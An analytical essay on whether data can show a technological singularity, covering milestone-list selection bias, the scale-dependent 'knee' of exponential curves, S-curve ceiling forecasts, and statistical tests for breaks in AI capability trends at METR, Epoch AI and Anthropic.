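The lists also narrow in scope as they approach the present. Modis's early milestones concern all life, such as the first cells with a nucleus. Later ones include the first orangutan, then the first modern humans, and finally the French and American revolutions. A comparable political change in another species would not have been listed. Smaller events therefore qualify nearer the present, which shortens the gaps even if no older events have been forgotten.

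### Extending the line to today

Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, extended it and found that the singularity should already be "right on our doorstep", not 40 years away.

Kevin Kelly reproduced Drum's extended chart in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the graph in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was due that year. Kelly thought that people at any other point in history would also have concluded it was about to happen, and he made a similar argument about exponential curves in general.

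In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said people may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then only after checking that the trend can continue. He said the milestone charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated.

He is right about the extension. A logarithmic axis that counts years before the present never reaches the present, because a tenth of a year ago is followed by a hundredth, then a thousandth, and so on. The line heads towards zero near the present because of how the axis works, so Drum's chart can't show that a singularity is due now or in 2045.

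But the reply doesn't address the selection objection. Kurzweil still says the charts show acceleration, which a biased choice of events could produce. Using a linear time axis doesn't help, because Korotayev's exponential, which would be a straight line on such a graph, fits the milestones very badly.

Kelly's argument also needs a correction, because it works only if Franklin chooses his own events. If he used Modis's list up to 1800, his last two milestones would be the Renaissance in 1461 and the Industrial Revolution in 1775, 314 years apart. If that gap was half the time remaining in 1461, the singularity would come in 2089, not 1800. To place it in 1800, Franklin would have to add more recent events that Modis left out. Whether he would have done so depends on how people choose milestones, which can't be determined from a graph.

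### Different events, similar curves

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about these lists until he fitted the curves. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing about each other and cited no sources in common, with Modis using works in English and Panov mainly works in Russian. Yet the fitted dates were only two years apart, and both curves were almost perfect hyperbolas. Korotayev concluded that the acceleration was real and followed a simple law.

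Their agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's quirks, but the two men could still share a bias. Both were looking back from about 2000, as were most of the scholars they read. Schmidhuber had already made this point about the historians Kurzweil cites, who were all Kurzweil's contemporaries.

The two lists also disagree about the events. Korotayev found that only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match closely. If the lists recorded the same real turning points, we would expect more overlap. Similar spacing between different events could come from two samples of a history that really was accelerating, but we would also expect it if people habitually space events this way.

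Some claims of independent agreement are overstated. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks never calculated such a date from their lists. Kurzweil also took one of his charts from Modis's list, so their two lists aren't independent.

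Korotayev also points to von Foerster's population formula, which has nearly the same shape and singularity date. Bellina and colleagues object that the two formulas describe different things. The number of people is proportional to 1/(time remaining) in the population formula, but in the milestone formula only the rate of milestones is, so their total number rises far more slowly. If each gap between milestones is half the time remaining, only about 30 milestones occur between a billion years left and one year left.

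### What older lists could reveal

Researchers could test whether the acceleration is real or a product of selective memory by comparing the events that chronologies and encyclopaedias from 1800, 1900 and 2000 treated as the greatest up to their own time. Suppose history was really accelerating towards 2029, with each gap between events about half as long as the one before. Each gap would then be about as long as the time left between its end and 2029, so the last gap should be at least about 229 years in the lists from 1800, 129 years in those from 1900 and 29 years in those from 2000. If selective memory produced the pattern, the gaps near the end should be equally short in all three sets, and later lists should converge on later dates.

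The researchers could also follow events from one period, such as the 18th century, through later lists. If the lists from 1800 included ten of them and those from 2000 included one, the drop would measure how quickly people stop treating events as milestones. They could then correct the modern lists for this effect and see how much acceleration remained. The lists could reflect both this effect and real acceleration, and population growth is already good evidence that some of the acceleration was real.

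Korotayev's comparison can't do this, because nearly all the sources date from 1970 or later. The few older examples are suggestive. The phases Henry Adams worked out in 1909 got shorter towards 1921, though he calculated their lengths from a rule instead of choosing events. The 1949 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* included tinned food among the seven greatest inventions, though few people today would rank it with fire and writing.

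Old lists can test only the human part of the record, since nobody in 1800 knew when life began. To test the earlier part, biologists would need to choose a rule before looking at the dates, such as counting every new body plan or every mass extinction above a certain size. They would then need to apply it equally to our ancestors and to all other life.

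## Does an exponential curve have a point where it takes off?

Exponential growth has no take-off point. A quantity that doubles every year grows by the same 100% in its fiftieth year as in its first, so there is no year when slow growth turns fast. But graphs of exponential growth often seem to show such a year, and some forecasts rely on it.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses the term "knee of the curve" for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He thought technology was just reaching its knee and would soon grow explosively. He marked the knee on a graph with a linear scale, and it would not have appeared on a logarithmic one.

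### Where the knee comes from

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a ten-year plot it ends at 1,024, so most of the earlier values lie close to the bottom of the page. The curve passes a tenth of its final height 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, because 3.3 doublings multiply a quantity by ten. The same is true wherever the plot ends:

| Plot ends in year | Final height | Curve passes a tenth of that height in year |
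|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 16.7 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 26.7 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 36.7 |

Someone looking at the ten-year plot would probably say that growth took off around year 7. On the 40-year plot, they would say year 37, and year 7 would be part of a long flat stretch.

This happens because 2^(t + 10) = 1,024 × 2ᵗ. Moving ten years along the curve multiplies every height by 1,024, so the last ten years of each plot look identical once the vertical axis is relabelled. With slower growth, the knee is further from the end of the plot, but it still moves as the end moves. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, output passes a tenth of its final level about 116 years before the plot ends, so people in any century could draw that graph and conclude that growth had taken off about a hundred years earlier.

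Even if we define the knee as the point where the drawn line bends most sharply, its position depends on how the graph is drawn. On a square plot of ten yearly doublings, the knee is in year 6.7, at 10% of the final height. On a square plot of 40 yearly doublings, it is in year 34.7, at 2.6% of the final height, and making the plot taller would move it again. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) draws the same exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

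Kurzweil illustrates the knee with lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and all of it when he returns a few weeks later, because seven doublings multiply their area by 128. The story is a good warning against waiting for a problem to look serious. But those seven doublings are special only because of the size of the lake. If the lake were a thousand times larger, the pads would need about ten more doublings to cover it.

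### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In his 2006 essay for The Technium, Kevin Kelly concluded that the singularity is "always near" and therefore meaningless. He used a series of plots by Philip Winston, the first of which shows progress seeming to become vertical in 30 years. When Winston extends the curve by another ten years, the stretch that looked vertical becomes nearly flat, and the new end of the curve looks vertical instead. If progress doubled every year, the old peak would be about a thousandth as high as the new one.

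Kelly is right about the knee, but he overstates the case when he writes that an exponential has an infinite slope at any end point, since its slope is always finite. His argument also doesn't work for hyperbolic growth. The hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 50 does so whether someone draws it up to year 30 or year 49, so the singularity is closer in year 49 than in year 30.

A smooth curve can still pass a point where something special happens. If a pan of water warms by 5°C a minute, the graph of its temperature is a straight line, and nothing in it up to 99°C shows that the water is about to boil. Kelly himself describes a possible threshold of this kind. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but can't design a mind better than its own, and he points out that people may not be able to either. Computing power could rise past the level needed to design such a mind without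 any bend in the curve.

Kelly also argued that people can't perceive this kind of transition while living through it. That may be true of language, which probably developed over many generations. The argument is less convincing for a change that takes ten or twenty years, since people can remember what life was like before.

In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He used the term to mean a horizon rather than an infinity. But he maintained that growth becomes explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels".

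His example was ARPANET, the network that developed into the internet. When it grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 20 million, then 40 million and 80 million. The curve looked the same on a logarithmic plot, but the consequences were much greater.

Kurzweil is right that equal doublings can have unequal effects. But "transformative" describes what a network does to people's lives, and we can't read that from the curve. Suppose the network starts at 10,000 computers and doubles every year. If it transforms daily life when it reaches a million computers, the take-off comes after about 6.6 years. If it has to reach 100 million, the take-off comes after about 13.3 years. To choose between these dates, we would have to study how people use the network.

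The effects may also have no threshold. Effects proportional to the number of computers grow exponentially too, with no take-off point. If each doubling brings the same benefit, the effects rise in a straight line, roughly as the Elo ratings of chess programs have.

Kurzweil's argument works best when there is a known target. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the rest in 15 years. If their annual output had doubled each year, they would have transcribed only a tenth of the genome after ten years but finished during the fourteenth. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising a talk by Kurzweil, reports that sceptics still thought they were right in year 10, and that the project finished on time. The threshold was the length of the genome, which people knew roughly before they started.

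Human ability can also mark such a point. Kurzweil notes that Garry Kasparov scorned chess computers in 1992 and lost to one five years later. But AI in general involves thousands of tasks, and machines can surpass people at them in different years.

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is really one smooth curve. That describes an exponential well, but because an exponential looks this way from every point, the curve can't support his claim in the same essay that "the takeoff has started". He needs separate evidence for that, such as signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

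### What if computing gets cheaper and little else changes?

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin questioned whether exponential progress in computing would make the whole economy take off. If computing power doubles every two years, it increases a thousandfold in twenty. Quiggin wrote that computers might then do mostly what they already did, only faster and at almost no cost, or they might take over more and more of the economy, as they had begun to do in photography and music.

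He thought the result depended on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people use when its price falls. If the elasticity is ε, then halving the price multiplies use by 2^ε and total spending by 2^(ε − 1). If the rest of the economy stays the same, small differences in ε have very large effects:

| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Spending after the price halves | Spending after 20 halvings |
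|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | one-sixteenth |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 1.15 times | 16 times |

In the middle row, people use a million times as much computing after 20 halvings, but its share of the economy stays the same. Suppose computing is 4% of output and improves by 41% a year, which is one doubling every two years. As long as its share stays at 4%, it adds about 1.6 percentage points to economic growth every year, so computing can keep growing exponentially without growth in the whole economy speeding up.

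Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1. If it is lower, computing eventually adds almost nothing to growth, and if it is higher, a growing part of the economy improves at the pace of computing. He thought the elasticity was slightly above 1 in 2005, because information technology had become a larger share of investment but directly drove only a small part of the economy.

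One reason it might stay near 1 is that some problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement. Quiggin gave weather forecasting as an example. If every extra day of accurate forecasts takes ten times as much computing, then a thousandfold increase adds only three days.

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin also pointed out how little had changed outside computing. Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him by post from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. One commenter replied that the cause of the delay was legal, since the publisher could have let him download the book. The reply is fair, but it also supports Quiggin's point that faster computers don't remove every other obstacle.

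Quiggin didn't rule out a take-off, and gave an example from a single industry. Productivity growth in communications had been 4 or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to about 70% a year around 1990 as communications became digital. Because the growth rate itself changed, there would be a corner even on a logarithmic plot, unlike the knee of an exponential, which disappears on one.

Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in late November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction about AI. He wrote that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents were developed. Otherwise, he thought it might transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unaffected, and most of the money invested in huge data centres would be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", and linked to a chart in which spending on tokens, the units of text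 that AI companies charge for, appeared to have levelled off.

A short pause in spending is weak evidence about the long-run elasticity, because firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI. AI is also getting more capable. A system that can suddenly do a new job may attract a lot of spending even if its price stays the same, so an elasticity estimated from earlier price cuts could be far too low. But Quiggin is still right on his main point, that a graph of falling computing costs doesn't show how much of the economy AI will change.

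### Is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

Theodore Modis goes further and denies that lasting exponential growth exists. In his 2012 chapter, he argues that natural growth follows the logistic curve, as the spread of a rumour does. On this view, an exponential is only the early part of an S-curve whose ceiling isn't visible yet.

To see when the two curves separate, let p be the S-curve's level as a share of its ceiling. The exponential that matches the S-curve's early growth is higher than it by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's current level:

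| S-curve's level, as a share of its ceiling | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Modis thinks most people would notice a 15% difference between the exponential and the S-curve, which appears when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. In introducing his table, he mistakenly describes the differences as fractions of the final ceiling. At 13%, the gap is 15% of the S-curve's current level and only about 2% of its ceiling. A gap of 15% of the ceiling wouldn't appear until the S-curve had reached 32% of its ceiling.

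Modis concludes that a process at Kurzweil's knee has only about seven to 14 times further to grow. But the table shows only that a trend that still looks exponential is probably below 13% of its ceiling. The ceiling would then be at least about eight times the current level, and it could be a million times that level.

To rule out a much higher ceiling, Modis argues that a process can't seriously affect society until it has achieved about 10% of its potential. He compares a process below that level to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. The 10% threshold is hard to accept as a general rule, because the internet could change the lives of its first hundred million users even if billions more were going to join them.

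He also tries to estimate the ceiling from the knee, although he had shown in 2006 that the knee has no fixed position. In that article, he put the knee of world population at 28% of its ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, and at 8% if it began in the 17th century. The same data therefore give a ceiling of either about four or about 12 times the level at the knee, depending on which historian's date we use.

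Unlike an exponential, an S-curve has something like a real knee. Its yearly gains increase fastest when it is 21% of the way to its ceiling, and this point doesn't move when we change the scale of the plot. But we can find it in advance only if we know the ceiling.

### One S-curve after another

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he had already made the same point about individual technologies and repeats that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. He expected engineers to stack circuits in three dimensions next.

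Kurzweil also objects to what Modis measures, such as the number of internet users, which has a limit. For computers, he again prefers computing per dollar to transistor counts, and says growth in computing per dollar had shown no sign of slowing. Better software adds to these gains. He cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, though this is only one problem.

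He goes too far when he replies that economic output has nothing to do with his thesis. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that the acceleration of progress applies to things ranging from human knowledge to "the size of the economy". If he wants to use economic growth as support, he has to accept evidence that it has slowed.

Modis had anticipated the argument about successive technologies. He accepts that one S-curve often follows another, but thinks the whole series fits inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too. In an earlier version of his case, Modis (2011) also said that periods of slow growth separate the smaller curves.

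US oil production had such a lull. It peaked in 1970 and declined for most of the next four decades, then more than doubled between 2008 and 2024 as companies learned to extract oil from shale. Computing shows much less sign of a lull, because engineers usually had the next technology working before the old one reached its limit.

The larger S-curve may well exist, but we can't tell from that how high its ceiling is. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a limit, and estimates that computing per dollar can still improve by a factor of trillions. So he and Modis disagree mainly about the height of the ceiling. Even Kurzweil's limit may not be very far off. A trillionfold improvement is only about 40 doublings, which would take about 40 years at one doubling a year.

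### How Modis's ceilings have fared

Modis has had at least one clear success. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. Other forecasters expected far worse, but the share leveled off near that figure by 1995 and later fell as treatment improved.

He was much less successful with the internet. His 2012 chapter put the ceiling on internet use at 72% of people in the United States and not much above 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected use to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He thought a new wave of growth would come, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

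According to the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, 6 billion people used the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not. About 70% of people outside the United States and the European Union were therefore online, more than twice his ceiling. The ITU (2025) gives 77% for Asia and the Pacific, 70% for the Arab States and 36% for Africa, and even the least developed countries reached 34%. His ceilings for rich countries also look too low, since 94% of people in high-income countries were online (Odendaal, 2026, *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*). Internet use seems to be following an S-curve, but with a much higher ceiling than he expected.

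Modis also fitted an S-curve to US economic output and predicted that growth would progressively slow from 2013, the curve's midpoint. An S-curve growing by 2% a year at its midpoint would rise by about 22% over the next 11 years, with growth slowing to about 1.6% a year by the end. Official figures show that US output, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 30% between 2013 and 2024, or roughly 2.5% a year.

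He had good reason to reject a single exponential, because the US economy grew by about 3.5% a year in the second half of the 20th century and has grown by only about 2% a year since. His S-curve fitted the earlier data better, with an error score of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. But an S-curve with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best S-curve can never fit noticeably worse than the best exponential. The better fit shows that growth has slowed, but the economy could have moved to a lower steady rate without approaching a ceiling.

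For Microsoft Windows, Modis used the time between releases, which he thought would be longest in the middle of the technology's S-curve and then get shorter. Windows XP had lasted longest, a little over five years, so he placed the midpoint there and expected the end by the late 2020s. But more than six years passed between Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021, so XP wasn't the peak.

World population shows how much the ceiling depends on the period chosen. In 2006 Modis fitted an S-curve to the 20th century and got a ceiling of 9 billion, not far below the peak of 10.3 billion that the UN now expects. When he fitted one to data at 50-year intervals from the year 0 to 2000, the ceiling was 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700. He gave an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, so even the low end was about 440 billion. He suggested that the smaller S-curve might be one step in the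 larger one, but the data can't show whether more steps will follow.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because growth has barely begun to slow. If a quantity has reached 5 and its ceiling is 100, its growth rate has fallen by 5% from its starting value, say from 2% a year to 1.9%. If the ceiling is 1,000, the rate has fallen only to 1.99%. Few historical records are good enough to distinguish these rates. The same problem affects Modis's milestone forecasts, which depend mostly on the few events since the Renaissance.

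Transistor counts show that forecasters can go wrong by assuming a ceiling or by assuming there isn't one. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. His latest example, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion, so his limit was about 25 billion. If the number had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached about 140 billion by 2023. Apple's M3 Max, released that year, had 92 billion. The exponential forecast was about 50% too high, but the chip had more than three times as many transistors as Modis's ceiling allowed.

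## Can data show that a break has happened or is coming?

People who extended the transistor trend and people who expected it to level off were both predicting how a known curve would continue. A break is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, such as a new way of training AI. People who say that AI progress has taken off may mean that a break is coming, that one has already happened, or that they know what caused it. Past data are poor evidence that a break is coming. They are much better evidence that one has happened, but identifying its cause usually requires other information.

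### Why early data can't date a turn

In April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. Forecasts are reliable for only a short time, after which the possible paths diverge extremely fast.

The height of an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, and so is the date of its turning point. Suppose an infection starts out growing by 20% a day and has now reached 1,000 people. If it follows an S-curve, today's growth rate determines both the ceiling and the day when new infections will peak:

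| Growth rate today | People eventually infected | Days until new infections peak |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10,000 | 11 |
| 19% | 20,000 | 15 |
| 19.5% | 40,000 | 18 |
| 19.9% | 200,000 | 26 |
| 20% | no limit | never |

Daily counts are rarely accurate enough to tell 18% from 20%. Tomorrow's total will differ by only about 2% between the first row and the last, but after 30 days the total will be about 9,800 people in one case and about 400,000 in the other.

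METR measures AI systems by their time horizons, the lengths of the tasks they complete about half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR avoids fitting an S-curve to these because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either.

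A break with a new cause is even harder to forecast, because the cause hasn't yet affected the data. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been for a rise of about 16 points over the next two years, about half the rise at the new pace.

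The change came at about the time developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Nobody could have predicted the change from the earlier scores. People inside the companies might have expected it because they knew about the new models, just as someone might expect an epidemic to slow because they know that schools will close on Monday.

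### How to find a break after it happens

Statisticians often use the Chow test to look for a past break. Suppose a score goes 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 30 over eight years. We first fit one straight line to all eight scores. The best fit rises by 2.8 points a year and misses the scores by 1 point on average.

We then split the record at some date and fit a separate line to each part. Here, a line that rises by 2 points a year and another that rises by 4 fit perfectly. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so we also have to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It clearly is if the scores are accurate to a tenth of a point, but not if each score could easily be wrong by 2 points.

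Suppose we have only the first six scores. The sixth is 22 instead of the expected 20, which could be the start of a faster trend or just one good year. A seventh score helps only a little, because a line fits any two points exactly. The test needs several results from after the break, so it can only confirm a break some time after it has happened.

Searching many dates for a break makes a false one more likely. If we test one date chosen in advance, we can set the test so that chance produces a false break 5% of the time. If we tried 20 dates and their results were independent, we would find at least one false break 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. To correct for this, we can generate many artificial records with no break, search each of them in the same way, and count how often the best split looks as good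 as the one in the real data.

The test can also find a break in a curve that bends gradually. If a score follows the square numbers from year 0 to year 10, the best place to split it is around year 5. If the record continues to year 20, the best place moves to around year 10. Like the knee, this apparent break moves as the record gets longer. A real break should stay where it is, so checking whether it moves as new results come in is useful. Epoch AI acknowledges that its paper on combining benchmarks assumes a single break, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

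### Acceleration can depend on the units

Chess programs have improved steadily on the Elo scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. More generally, a change of units can make any curve that keeps rising either straight or accelerating.

Test scores usually have no natural unit, unlike counts of people or kilowatt-hours. IQ scores, for example, are based on how people rank against each other, and nobody can check that going from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. The points on a capabilities index likewise depend on the statistical model that combines the tests. The claim that AI now gains twice as many points a year is therefore weaker than the claim that a car has doubled its speed.

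Taking logarithms can straighten a gradual bend in a curve, but it can't remove a sharp corner. A sudden break in test scores is therefore better evidence of a real change than a gradual bend is, unless the scale itself produces the break. That could happen if the tests included many questions at one level of difficulty and few at the next.

One recent test found a break with one measure but not with another, using the same experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models released since 2023 eight research problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried out the work. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip. Human experts worked on the same problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

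Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently each model used computing time to reach a given result. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. They found the date of the break by searching the data, and after correcting for that search, they calculated that chance would produce such a clear break less than once in a thousand tries. But when they measured only the quality of the final results, they found no significant break. Quality had doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

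Both can be true because research runs usually make most of their progress early. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs 30 more hours for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach that 90% is a quarter as efficient as the expert, while a second model that reaches the expert's final score in 40 hours is equally efficient. The second model's score is only 11% higher than the first's, but it is four times as efficient.

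Which measure matters depends on the question. If AI companies are short of computing power, halving the time a model takes to get the same result is like doubling the number of chips. If they need results that nobody could get before, the final scores are more relevant.

### Has AI progress sped up since 2023?

METR's time horizons have a more meaningful unit than most test scores, but their growth rate depends on where we start measuring. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and much faster in recent years. These are the doubling times with the old and new sets of tasks, along with where each new trend would lead one year after Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours:

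| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 90 hours |

We would expect shorter doubling times in later periods if progress were speeding up. But changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, without any change in the models. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks were probably of a slightly different kind. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

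The next important result, for Claude Opus 4.6, was too uncertain to settle which trend was right. The model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the three trends in the table would have put its horizon at roughly 7, 8 and 10 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

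In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. The models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

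Epoch AI's index gives more support for a break. Epoch AI finds that progress on the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted results it hadn't used, which helps keep a flexible curve from winning just because it fits noise. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three, two separate straight lines predicted best.

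The agreement among these three measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They cover many of the same models and consist mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train reasoning models to do. So the evidence for a faster pace since 2024 is good for checkable tasks but weaker for AI in general.

### A second break at Anthropic?

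In autumn 2026 METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up again. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

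That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

A steeper line can also come from a single jump. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a company releases a much larger model that adds 10 points at once. A line from the start of that year to the end rises by 25 points, although the pace before and after the jump is the same. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit such a one-time jump, but argues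 that the unreleased models rule it out.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. The data therefore favour some increase in the slope over a jump alone, but they don't tell us how large it is.

Anthropic's own publications had given similar numbers. According to Mowshowitz, two of its system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at about 1.7 times and at least 1.5 times. In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

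With this much uncertainty, it makes little sense to ask whether the factor is just above or just below 2. The difference matters more for Anthropic's safety rules, because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

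Outsiders can't fully check any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed evidence.

### What made the line steeper?

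The slope of a trend line can't show why a company is progressing faster. The company may have more money, chips or researchers, someone may have found a better training method, or AI may be helping to develop AI. Only the last of these is the feedback loop that Good described.

METR had some of the information needed to estimate how much of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at Anthropic's computing power and staff as well as its test scores, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

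METR also thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the line first steepened. So even if AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, it may not have caused the break.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic learned a method that OpenAI already had. Commenting on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) looks at each company's models separately. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so neither became four times as fast. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so large-scale training of reasoning models could explain both.

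The comparison also makes it less likely that the two breaks are only an artifact of the index's units. If points had become easier to gain above a certain score, each company should have sped up soon after passing that score. Anthropic was close behind the leaders in 2024, but its pace changed more than a year after OpenAI's.

A new training method would probably make the line steeper once and then leave it straight. AI that keeps getting better at research could bend the line upwards repeatedly, unless research gets harder just as quickly. About a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell these patterns apart. METR's unpublished evidence may be enough, but for now its estimate of 80% is an informed judgement that nobody outside METR can check.

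The AI industry can also seem to be speeding up for reasons that can't last. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that one unusually strong result might come from a large increase in training compute that a company can't repeat. He also noted that Anthropic's rapid growth was driving an apparent acceleration in AI revenue, which could end now that the company had caught up with OpenAI.

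### Can AI do the research itself?

Another way to look for the feedback loop is to test AI systems on research problems. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly because the experts had to be paid. If real AI research were like these eight problems, AI could already do much of it better and far more cheaply.

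The problems were easier than real research in one important way, because every researcher could check progress against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, efficiency fell by more than half for both models tested, from 1.12 to 0.54 for the newer one and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older one. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it was proportionally similar for both models. Messier problems may therefore lower the trend line without making it less steep.

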